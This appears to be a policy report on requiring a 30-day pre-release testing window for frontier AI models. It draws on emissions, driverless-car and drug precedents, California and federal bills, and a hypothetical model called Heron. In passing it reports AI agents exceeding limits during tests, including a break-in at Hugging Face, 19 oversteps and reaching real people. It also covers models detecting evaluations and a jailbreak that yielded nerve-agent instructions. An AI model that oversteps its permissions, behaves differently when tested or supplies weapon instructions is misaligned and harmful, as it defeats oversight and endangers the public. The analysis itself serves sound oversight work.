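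Volkswagen's diesel cars showed that a test can be unreliable when the product can detect it. The company installed software that detected the laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They passed certification for years, until independent researchers measured the exhaust of moving cars and regulators followed up. Evaluation awareness in AI models creates the same gap between test results and real use, although a model can develop it without any engineer intending to cheat. The remedy for cars was to measure emissions in ordinary use after sale as well as in the laboratory.

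California needs federal permission to enforce its own emissions standards for new vehicles. *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dates the state's first statewide efforts to control vehicle pollution to 1957. In 1967, Congress barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles, mainly to spare manufacturers a patchwork of rules, but made an exception for California because of its head start. The state must show that its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. EPA must then grant a waiver unless it finds that California's judgement is arbitrary, that the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they conflict with another section of the Clean Air Act.

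For half a century this worked well for California. EPA granted more than 100 waivers and fully denied only one request. In 1977 Congress let other states copy California's standards, and by 2025 seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. The board estimates that states that follow California account for about 40 percent of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles. The federal government also borrowed from California, including for its first emissions standards.

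Then in February 2025 EPA relabelled three waivers as "rules", which Congress can cancel with a simple majority in the Senate. Congress cancelled all three, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June. One of the waivers supported California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California and ten other states sued the day Trump signed, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards* shows that a court heard argument on the government's motion to dismiss in February 2026, and the case was still pending in November.

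EPA tried the same manoeuvre on six more waivers in June and July 2026. This time a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction on September 2 that requires EPA to withdraw or correct the relabelling, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026). *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that senior Republican senators have appealed to a higher court to overturn the ruling, and that the Senate has effectively run out of time to repeal the rules by this route.

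The waiver programme supports the view that one large state can raise standards across the country, but it also shows how quickly a state can lose that role. California had built its standards over decades, under presidents of both parties, and it lost three waivers in four months.

### What permits for driverless cars did and did not prevent

In 2023, a company needed permission from two California agencies to charge for rides in a driverless car. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether the car could use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether the company could carry paying passengers. Companies did their own test driving, at first with a human ready to take over, and submitted data and safety certifications. Neither agency gave the cars a standard driving test.

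On August 10, 2023, the commission allowed General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

Years of staged testing had not prevented this, probably because the situation was so unusual. But the DMV could suspend Cruise's driverless permits without first winning a lawsuit, and it did so on October 24. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. A regulator that relies on a company's own data needs a way to check it, especially after an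 accident.

California's permit requirement also kept out a company that refused to apply. In December 2016, Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. California had moved the risk to another state at least as much as it had reduced it, though a permit might not have saved the pedestrian, since the car had a safety driver, as California would have required.

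### How far the comparison holds

Engineers agree on how to measure the grams of pollutant a car on rollers emits per mile, but nobody has an equivalent figure for Heron. Its score on a cyberattack test can depend on how many tokens the evaluator allows, and experts disagree about what score should stop a launch. On this view, a legislature that requires a test before there is an agreed measure is likely to get little more than paperwork.

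But several of these regimes began before there was an agreed way to measure what they regulate. When Congress debated California's exception in 1967, Senator George Murphy argued that the state would act as "a testing agent for various types of controls". California issued permits for driverless cars without an agreed measure of how safely a computer drives. EPA officials compared their work after the 2016 chemical law to "building an airplane as they fly it". Merger officials still have to predict prices and competition, and lawyers dispute those predictions in court.

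A law doesn't have to wait for mature science, but starting early can delay companies. EPA had to write its guidance while it was reviewing chemicals, and companies waited in the meantime. An immature test is less burdensome if a company may proceed when the reviewer doesn't respond in time, because a confused or overloaded reviewer can then delay a launch by a month at most. It also helps if the government keeps measuring the harm the test is meant to prevent. California could check its emissions tests against the air in Los Angeles, but there is no similar ongoing measurement of how much models help people planning attacks.

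The second common contrast, that drugs and cars have stable designs while developers keep changing their models, is only partly true. FDA acknowledges that a company may significantly change the direction or scope of a drug study once it has begun, and driverless cars receive software updates. But a change to an AI model can more easily escape notice. A drug company generally has to tell FDA before it makes an important change to a trial, while Larkfield could lift a filter or connect Heron to new tools in an afternoon, and its evaluator might never hear about it.

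The most important difference may be how many people the product reaches when the wait ends. The 30-day drug rule applies to a first trial, often with a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision. Before the company can sell the drug, it has to complete further trials, and the FDA has to actively approve the drug rather than simply not object. Heron could have millions of users on its first day of public release. The closest match to the drug rule would be a 30-day wait before Larkfield gives Heron to three business partners on June 10, followed by a separate decision, based partly on the partners' experience, about whether to release it to everyone.

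## State proposals and how a short testing window would work

Before a state can make Larkfield wait 30 days, it needs people who can test Heron in that time. California began arranging for them in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside evaluators. In December, legislators introduced bills that would place evaluators inside AI companies and delay some of the companies' own use of new models.

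### Who may check a model

SB 813 lets California certify independent verification organizations, private bodies that review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The legislature approved it on August 31, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who check whether a model or system complies with state law. Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

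An auditor could confirm that Larkfield had published every document the law requires even if Heron's filter let nerve-agent instructions through. A testing window therefore depends more on SB 813's verifiers than on AB 1405's auditors.

An earlier version of AB 1405, described in an analysis for the California Senate, would have required auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, pay a fee and disclose their protocols. The agency would have kept any report submitted through a channel on its website until ten years after the auditor left the register. These duties applied only to "covered audits", those required by state statute. SB 53 doesn't require any audits, so if that definition survived, the register alone won't cause frontier developers to be audited.

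Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued September 18, sets deadlines for both laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria and application procedure for verification organizations by May 1, 2027. It must carry out a second set of duties, apparently those for the register of auditors, by December 1, 2027. The state is therefore unlikely to certify anyone before the summer of 2027, and a testing window that opened sooner would need evaluators chosen some other way.

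The order also told the agency to report by mid-November on whether several changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

- making large frontier developers host verification organizations on site for periodic audits and evaluations
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
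- adding loss-of-control incidents to the list of incidents that developers must report

Under the second idea, a verification organization would decide which standards were adequate for verification. This is a poor arrangement if the organization also wants developers' business, because it would then have a reason to choose lenient standards.

### The report of November 18

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations in the agency's report. The state, rather than companies or verifiers, would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without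 human input.

The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford, who once advised the US AI Safety Institute.

Testing at every stage would cover the months when only Larkfield's staff use Heron, which a rule about releases misses. It would also give evaluators time to get to know the model. But it would not by itself set a date by which somebody must decide whether the model can be released, as a testing window does. Without that date, an evaluator with permanent access could still be writing up its concerns on the day of the launch.

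### AB 1 and evaluators inside the company

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would turn several of these recommendations into law. Bauer-Kahan introduced it on December 7. The Assembly's speaker is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor, which Mowshowitz says happens only a handful of times a year. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session starts in earnest on January 4. Newsom will have left office before the bill could reach a governor's desk, so the decision would fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

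Mowshowitz explains that AB 1 treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The bill requires assessments before internal use and before release, and Larkfield's would therefore have had to cover how much Heron could help build its successor as well as whether it could help with a weapon.

Larkfield would also have had an outside evaluator on site, because AB 1 requires large frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators, whom the state would assign. State assignment matters as much as access, because it means Larkfield could not turn away an evaluator to avoid an awkward report. Anthropic could decline to let Britain's AISI test Mythos 5.1 because that arrangement was voluntary.

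The bill shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It also widens the definition to include loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. Under the wider definition, OpenAI would presumably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state already has some recourse under existing law, and White reports that Bonta has sued OpenAI over the break-in, claiming that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. But a lawsuit filed months later can't help another company while its systems are under attack.

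A report written within an hour will often be wrong about the details. AISI stopped its own runaway tests within an hour of the first alert, but it had to go through the records afterwards to find that agents had overstepped 19 times. A sensible rule would require a few facts immediately and a fuller account later, without punishing honest errors in the first report.

The nerve-agent jailbreak of June 20 might not count as an incident under AB 1. A tester asked for the instructions and Heron supplied them, so the model did not escape anyone's control. The embedded evaluator might well hear about it anyway, and could tell the Office of Emergency Services.

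That office could then use the bill's strongest power, which is to issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a developer disclose information about one. Newsweek reports that these orders could include suspending a model's training, use or release. On paper, this is enough to stop the June 30 launch, but a power meant for emergencies is poorly suited to routine launch decisions. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that a flaw in a product the public doesn't have yet is not an emergency, and the state's lawyers could reply that three business partners had been using it since June 10.

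AB 1 would therefore provide an assessment, an evaluator and a power to stop a release. Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention a fixed number of days between the assessment and the launch. Without one, Larkfield could finish its assessment on June 29 and launch the next morning, though this would be risky with an evaluator watching. A short extra clause would create a testing window by requiring Larkfield to give the evaluator the release version at least 30 days before launch.

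The state could also go much further. Mowshowitz lists SB 11, another of the December bills, as an outright moratorium. He strongly supports AB 1, provided its technical problems are fixed.

### SB 27 and the wait before internal use

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is mainly about the pace of research. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, safety and serving customers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would start on April 1, 2027:

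- a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that goes to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents
- a delay before the developer can use a new model to automate that research

Both limits would apply to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five companies and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the delay blank.

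A cap on the share of its chips that a company can use for research still lets it use more as its total grows. If Larkfield had 100,000 chips and the cap were 60 percent, it could use 60,000 of them for research. It could legally use 72,000 if it owned 120,000 chips and found customers for the other 48,000. The cap therefore favours companies with a large business outside research.

The delay runs from the developer's last change to the model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train and evaluate the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to speed up frontier research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), suggesting a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

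Neither proposal delays a release. If Larkfield stopped changing Heron's weights on May 31, a 60-day wait would keep the company from using the model in its own research until July 30, and a 90-day wait until August 29. Customers could still have Heron on June 30. Giving the public a model before the company's own researchers makes sense if the worry is that AI research will move faster than anyone can supervise it, but it does nothing to stop a customer from asking the model for instructions for a nerve agent.

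With a new model every 120 days, a 60-day wait would leave Larkfield's researchers using the previous model half the time. They would lose less if the two models were similar, which is presumably why Amodei limits the wait to much stronger models. Under SB 27, any change to the weights restarts the wait. A company that retrained Heron every month would never have a version old enough to use, so it would have to keep one copy unchanged until the wait ended.

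Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their criticisms more credible. They point out that models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt. Training methods are probably improving so fast that a new model under that threshold can already beat the larger, several-month-old model that the delay would allow, so researchers could switch to small new models. A start-up could also do AI research as a customer using the newest model, and the results might reach the developer.

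Independent checks of the monthly reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit until then. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or an unspecified share of worldwide revenue, whichever is more. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year or so, and call that quite optimistic.

Some people at the companies involved want the bills anyway. OpenAI's Jason Wolfe supports both, according to Mowshowitz, and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda has called them urgent.

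A legislature could combine a research delay with a release window. If both started on the day Larkfield finalized Heron's weights, the same evaluator could test the model once for both purposes. The evaluator could report after 30 days on the model's release, then use the remaining weeks to study what it might do when Larkfield's researchers use it.

### Thirty days with Heron

A release window would need a timetable, and the one below is invented. In this example, an agency runs the process and an outside evaluator does the testing. As with drug trials and mergers, Larkfield may launch if the agency doesn't decide in time.

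| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| May 18 | Larkfield files a notice | The agency decides whether it is complete |
| June 1 | The evaluator gets access and the clock starts | The agency decides whether the access is good enough |
| June 1 to 20 | Tests | The evaluator chooses them, within the state's standards |
| June 22 | Draft findings | The evaluator |
| June 22 to 25 | Reply and repairs | Larkfield |
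| June 26 to 28 | Retest | The evaluator |
| June 29 | Release, conditions or a stop order | The agency |
| From June 30 | Launch or appeal | A court, if Larkfield challenges the decision |

**Notice.** The notice would identify the exact version of Heron, describe how Larkfield plans to release it, and include the company's own test results. Two weeks' warning would give the agency time to assign an evaluator, and the evaluator time to build any software it needs for the tests. A ballot measure proposed for California in early 2026 included a simpler duty. Companies would have to notify a new seven-member commission before expanding an AI system's capabilities, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). That wording would cover many small updates, so a notice for each new model or major change would be easier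 to manage.

On June 1 the evaluator gets the release version, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and an engineer who answers questions the same day. If that second version doesn't arrive until June 6, the clock should stop for five days, because otherwise a developer could use up the testing window by delaying access. The agency should have no other easy way to stop the clock. EPA's reviews of new chemicals ran far beyond 90 days, largely because applicants felt unable to refuse the agency's requests to pause the clock.

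**Tests.** The evaluator runs the quick capability tests first, so that by about June 5 it knows which dangers to spend the rest of its time on. It then tries to break the safeguards and watches how Heron behaves in long tasks. Larkfield's three business partners were due to get the model on June 10. A strict window would make them wait too. A milder one would let them start on time if testing had found nothing serious in the first nine days, and the evaluator could learn from how they used the model.

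Larkfield must not change the model during this period. If it retrains Heron on June 12, the evaluator will have spent 11 days testing a version that Larkfield won't release. Changing the filter is less disruptive, because the evaluator can keep its capability results and repeat only the safeguard tests.

**Draft findings and reply.** The evaluator should report a finding like the nerve-agent jailbreak without waiting for the draft. It tells Larkfield and the agency on June 20, and Larkfield starts work on the filter that day. The draft follows on June 22. Larkfield can correct factual errors and mark trade secrets for removal from the public version, but it can't edit the conclusions.

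Larkfield has about five days to repair the filter, and the evaluator has only three to retest it. Three testers working eight hours a day could spend a total of 72 hours trying to break the new filter. A new jailbreak in the second hour would show that the repair had failed. If nobody succeeded in 72 hours, the agency would know that the original phrasing and its obvious variants no longer worked, and that a new attack would take more effort than a casual user is likely to make.

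**Decision.** The evaluator reports what it found, and the agency decides what to do about it. Separating the two roles lets the evaluator admit to uncertainty without appearing to approve or ban a product. The agency has three choices:

- It can let the launch go ahead.
- It can attach conditions. Heron might have to refuse all detailed questions about certain chemicals until the filter passes another test, or launch first to customers whose identity Larkfield has checked.
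- It can issue a stop order, with written reasons and an expiry date, so that Larkfield knows what it has to fix and isn't left waiting indefinitely.

The hardest case is an inconclusive result. After three weeks, the evaluator may have seen no misconduct but many signs that Heron identified the situation as a possible test. Stop orders on that basis would block nearly every new model. A more reasonable response is to allow release with conditions, such as close monitoring for the first two months and a duty to report anything resembling the behaviour the evaluator was looking for.

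Courts would need to act quickly too. If Larkfield wins its appeal in November, the victory is worth little, since Heron may be close to obsolete by then. A statute could require a hearing within ten days of a stop order, and end the order if the state can't show good grounds for it within that time.

### Staff, security and computing

With about 32 new models a year above AB 1's threshold, an average of 2.6 would be in a 30-day window at any one time. If launches came at random times, three teams would be too few about 27 percent of the time, because more than three models would be in the window. Six teams would be enough over 98 percent of the time, but on average more than half of them would have no model to test. Real launches cluster more than random ones, so even six teams might be too few in a busy month. The count of 32 is probably too high for AB 1's strictest duties, which apply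 only to large developers.

If a team had eight people and each cost $400,000 a year, six teams would cost about $19 million a year, nearly twice CAISI's annual budget. Testers also need to build new simulated networks, update question sets and retest models after launch, and they could do this work when they would otherwise be idle. The agency could also lend idle teams to other states.

The agency itself could have fewer staff, perhaps a dozen people to check notices, read findings and write orders. Some of them would need enough technical knowledge to disagree with an evaluator, because otherwise the agency would approve whatever its contractor recommended.

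Computing is cheap at first but can become expensive as testers allow more tokens. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attacks. At that limit, ten attempts on each of ten networks would use 10 billion tokens and cost $100,000, assuming a price of $10 per million. Allowing ten times as many tokens, which can matter for the strongest models, would cost $1 million per model and $32 million a year. It would be fairer for the developer to supply the tokens, since it owns the computers and wants to release the model. The statute should then set a minimum, because Larkfield might otherwise supply too few to reveal what Heron can do.

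The state would also acquire dangerous information. An evaluator's notes on Heron would include the phrasing that got past its filter and possibly the instructions themselves. The agency should keep as little of this information as it can and exempt the notes from public records requests. It can avoid holding the weights by testing on Larkfield's servers, under an agreement that forbids Larkfield from using the logs to train Heron's successor.

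The evaluators also need a well-sealed environment for the tests. AISI's models reached real people from inside a government test, and a certified private body with less money could do worse. The state should inspect the environment before the first test and require monitoring that can stop a run automatically.

A state can't buy a test of whether Heron could help with a nuclear weapon, because the answer depends partly on classified facts that state employees can't normally access. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that government testing before release should be mandatory for the most advanced models, partly because governments hold sensitive data that others lack. It describes a system in which companies test their own models, qualified outsiders assess them, and government tests for the most consequential risks. A state could cover the outside assessments and much of the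 government testing, but for nuclear risks it would have to accept a federal result, if the federal government was willing to share one.

### What the delay costs

If Larkfield releases a model every 120 days, a 30-day testing window is 25 percent of the cycle. But Larkfield would spend part of that time testing its own model and preparing the launch anyway. If 20 of the 30 days overlap with that work, the window adds only 10 days, or about 8 percent.

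| | Days between releases | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| No window | 120 | 3.0 |
| 30 days added | 150 | 2.4 |
| 10 days added | 130 | 2.8 |

The table assumes that Larkfield can't start on the next model until Heron is out. In practice its researchers would begin the next training run while the evaluators worked, so every model would arrive 10 or 30 days late but the company would still release three a year. The window would therefore mostly cause a one-time delay, with little lasting effect on the pace of progress. Work that depends on customers' experience with a model would still be delayed each time, because it can't start until the model is released.

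An overlap of 20 days is realistic for some launches. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. But AISI had Claude Opus 4.6 for only three working days, and if Anthropic hadn't frozen the model before giving AISI access, nearly all of a 30-day window would have been extra delay. A company can increase the overlap by freezing the model sooner and preparing the product around it, but it then gives up the improvements it would have made in the last few weeks.

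The delay would also cost Larkfield less than Heron's full revenue for those days, because many customers would keep paying for its previous model. If Heron earned $10 million a day and the previous model earned $7 million, each day of delay would cost $3 million, and 10 days would cost $30 million rather than $100 million. With no overlap, the cost would be $90 million.

Suppose the only danger was an incident causing $1 billion in damage, the lowest amount that counts as catastrophic under the state laws. To justify a cost of $30 million, the testing window would have to reduce the chance of that incident by 3 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from testing one model. If the incident would cause $100 billion in damage, a reduction of 0.03 points would be enough. The case for a window therefore depends on the worst outcomes, whose probability nobody can measure well.

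Larkfield's revenue is an imperfect measure of what the public loses. Customers usually value a product at more than its price, and a hospital that could have used Heron in June has to do without it until July. Defenders also lose time if the new model would have helped them repair software. The partner access in the timetable above would reduce that loss, and urgent safety fixes should be exempt from the wait.

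A short delay can hurt a company more when it waits alone than when its competitors have to wait too. If Larkfield waited 30 days by choice, a rival could launch in the gap and take its customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, told reporters that developers skip basic safety practices for this reason: "Nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind," as White quotes him. If every company has to wait, none gains a lead by cutting its testing short, at least among companies the law can reach.

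### Independence and supply

Evaluators now depend heavily on the companies they evaluate. Developers decide who gets access, and some have had a say over what the evaluator may publish. If the state assigned evaluators, they would no longer face the threat of losing access. But if Larkfield paid its evaluator directly, the evaluator would still have a reason to please the company. Larkfield could instead pay a fee to the state, which would pay the evaluator the same amount whatever the results.

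Pressure on an embedded evaluator builds more slowly. Someone who has worked beside Larkfield's engineers for two years knows the systems well and can spot an omission that a visitor would miss. But that person may also have become friends with the engineers and may hope to earn a salary like theirs one day. The state could move evaluators between companies every year or two and bar them from joining a company they had recently evaluated. However, rotation would lose some of the evaluators' knowledge of each company, and few specialists will take a modestly paid job that rules out the best-paid ones.

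SB 813 creates another difficulty because its verifiers both look for risks and recommend remedies. If a verifier tells Larkfield how to repair Heron's filter and then tests the repair, it is evaluating its own advice. In the timetable above, a different team should do the retest, or at least a tester who had no part in the advice.

The state also has its own interests. Bonta sponsors both bills and is suing a developer they would cover. If an evaluator's notes can become evidence in a later lawsuit, Larkfield's engineers will talk to the evaluator with a lawyer in the room, and the evaluator will learn less. A legislature could protect what employees tell an evaluator in good faith while leaving the company liable for concealment. Some of Larkfield's critics would dislike this protection because it might shield a company that had admitted carelessness.

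A shortage of evaluators would make all of these problems harder to solve. Six teams of eight would need 48 specialists, and stationing four more at each of eight developers would bring the total to 80. Most people who can attack a frontier model's safeguards or judge a virology protocol already work for developers, a few small nonprofits or government institutes. If only two or three groups can test for biological risk, the state can't easily disqualify the one that did paid work for Larkfield last year.

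Certification might attract new firms, including weak ones, because a legal duty would guarantee them work. A firm that has never broken a filter will report that it couldn't break Heron's, and that report would look the same as one from a skilled firm that found the filter sound. The state could screen applicants by giving them an older model with known flaws and seeing how many they find in two weeks. The criteria due on May 1, 2027 would be a good place to include this test, well before any launch depends on the result.

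If evaluators remain scarce, a legislature could start by requiring the full 30 days only for a developer's most capable model and any model whose weights the developer plans to publish, and ask for a one-week check on the rest. A longer window for every model would spread the same few evaluators more thinly, and nobody would be testing on some of the extra days.

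## Arguments for state and for federal mandates

People who agree that someone should test frontier models before release often disagree about which government should require it. The 30-day timetable for Heron would be much the same under a California agency or a federal one, but the choice affects how soon testing could start, what the testers would know and how many times a developer might have to undergo testing.

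### Why a state might go first

Supporters of state action point to Congress's record. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but Congress did not pass its own rules for frontier models. In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

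States have moved much faster than Congress. California went from vetoing SB 1047 to enacting SB 53 in a year. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act took about two months from introduction to signature, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan in *The new frontier*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues for a federal law but accepts that state laws have been far easier to pass.

Moving fast has also led to mistakes. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. By then the state faced a lawsuit that the Justice Department had joined, and a court had paused enforcement, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. A rushed testing law could also fail if the testing window opened before the state had certified any evaluators. Larkfield would then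 have to wait 30 days while nobody tested Heron.

California has an advantage because most of the relevant employees live there. State officials can visit the offices and talk to staff, and an embedded evaluator would not have to move across the country. Bullock doubts that New York's financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely. A developer could leave California, as Uber's test cars did, but it would have to persuade its researchers to move too.

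A large state's rule can also protect people elsewhere. Developers usually launch a model across the country at once, so if Heron needed a test before Californians could use it, Larkfield might delay the whole launch. Carmakers have often built to California's standards for a similar reason. But withholding an online service from one state is much cheaper than building a separate car for it. In the earlier example, a delay of 10 days cost Larkfield $30 million. If its customers were spread evenly across the country, about 12 percent would be Californians, and making only them wait would cost $3.6 million. A state could keep developers from avoiding the test this way by requiring it before something Larkfield does in California, such as letting its staff use Heron, rather than before sales there.

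The last argument is that states can try out rules before Congress imposes them nationwide. This has already worked for transparency. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, copies some of SB 53's provisions almost word for word. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues argue that California's experience can offer real-world evidence for federal policy.

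No state has tried a testing window, so Congress has no results to learn from. The states have also made their laws so similar that comparing them shows little. Congress would learn more from one state with a 30-day window than from ten with the same publishing requirement, provided the state published how long tests took, what they found and how many launches they delayed.

### Why Washington might be better placed

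OpenAI makes the most detailed case for federal testing of any developer. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access to classified systems. He also wants the best testers to examine the most capable models, which is harder if several governments compete for those testers.

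This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons and partly convincing for hacking. Anyone with the skill can build a simulated company network, but a government that knows what foreign hackers can already do can better judge how much Heron would add to their abilities. The argument is least convincing for safeguards and conduct, because testers need skill and computing power, but not classified information, to get past Heron's filter or to see whether it misuses a password.

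Bullock argues for a federal mandate on administrative grounds. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to write them. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. In his view, Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex programme for companies based elsewhere, while the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing and enforcing technical rules. He also points out that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

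The federal advantage is largely potential, however. CAISI's current budget of $10 million would not pay for the six testing teams in the earlier estimate. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year, but Congress would have to pass it and then provide the money. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If Lutnick doesn't want to use CAISI's expertise, the agency could do little even with enough funding and staff. California, meanwhile, has started work on criteria for verification organizations since Bullock wrote in July.

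OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal requirement that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, within a deadline set by statute. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and developers would have to disclose its findings and how they had responded. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. If a tester found the nerve-agent jailbreak on June 20, the disclosure could embarrass Larkfield, but the company could still launch the model.

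Under OpenAI's plan, the federal test would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI gives no date for that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan looks like a list of duties but is a sequence of steps, some of which depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. The order also matters for states, because OpenAI would have Congress displace state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place. If "in place" meant the day the president signed the law, there could be years with neither a state nor a federal test.

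### Who gets to decide for the country

About 88 percent of Americans live outside California and can't vote for its legislators. If Heron's launch everywhere depended on a decision in California, a hospital in Ohio might wait for a model because of officials Ohioans had no say in choosing. Lehane warns against states "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country".

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), who wrote the Great American AI Act, are also concerned about people whose states do nothing. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they argue that protection should not depend on a person's zip code. One state's rule might happen to protect people in other states, but only a national law would guarantee that protection.

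The best reply is that Congress can override state laws whenever it can agree on how. In 2025, nearly every senator voted against a pause on state AI regulation. The proposed pause was very broad, so the vote doesn't show that senators would welcome a testing window in California, but it does make it hard to argue that states are acting without the nation's consent.

Lehane's own position also complicates the objection. He praises what OpenAI calls reverse federalism, in which a few large states pass matching laws that create a national standard in practice, but people in Ohio had no vote on those laws either. His distinction must be about what the states require, since he accepts disclosure, incident reporting and audits but not technical reviews of models. That may be a sensible division of work, but the argument for it is about expertise rather than democracy.

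### Does competition with China favour a federal rule?

According to CSIS, the Trump administration has built its AI policy around winning the race with China. The argument for federal control is that someone has to weigh the danger of releasing a model against the danger of falling behind, and only federal officials have both the intelligence reports and the responsibility for defence. A state legislature would face no political consequences if its caution helped a foreign military.

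But a federal wait delays a release as much as a state wait of the same length, so most of this argument supports a short window, whether a state or the federal government runs the tests. In AISI's cyber tests, two recent Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading closed models. Thirty days is between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because work on Heron's successor would continue during the wait. The federal government also considers a wait of up to 30 days acceptable when developers agree to it.

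The number of waiting periods matters more, because a developer that had to satisfy several states one after another could lose much of its lead. This is one reason people who make the argument about China usually also warn about a patchwork of state laws.

### Has a patchwork appeared?

Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in the 2026 sessions, but very few of them concern frontier models. Almost 100 of the bills were about chatbots, and at least a dozen of those became law. Others covered health insurance, deepfakes or workplace surveillance. A startup that offers an AI tutor in twelve states may well face twelve sets of rules, which is a serious problem for the startup but poor evidence that a frontier developer faces conflicting safety tests.

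The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois have become more alike. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in mid-2025 that New York's bill, unlike California's, would have barred some risky releases. New York has since matched California, and Illinois followed the same model but added yearly audits. Engine concedes that the states most important to AI development now share a template.

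Some differences remain, such as the deadlines for reporting a safety incident. Even specialists can find these hard to track. CSIS gives the usual Illinois deadline as 15 days, while the Future of Privacy Forum gives it as 72 hours. A developer can handle differing deadlines by always meeting the shortest one. Audits are similar, since Larkfield would hire one auditor to comply with Illinois law and no other state forbids it.

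The patchwork claim has been mostly wrong about frontier safety so far, partly because states dropped their most demanding proposals. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. The bills California introduced in December could end the agreement among states, because neither New York nor Illinois requires embedded evaluators or a delay before internal research use. Agreement on which documents to publish is also weak evidence that states would agree on how to test a model.

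Small developers would mostly avoid a testing requirement, because legislators have aimed the heaviest rules at large companies. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a revised federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, has three tiers. Any developer above the computation threshold would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Those with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published framework and a yearly audit. Only developers above $5 billion and $10 billion on those measures, roughly five companies, would need ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization.

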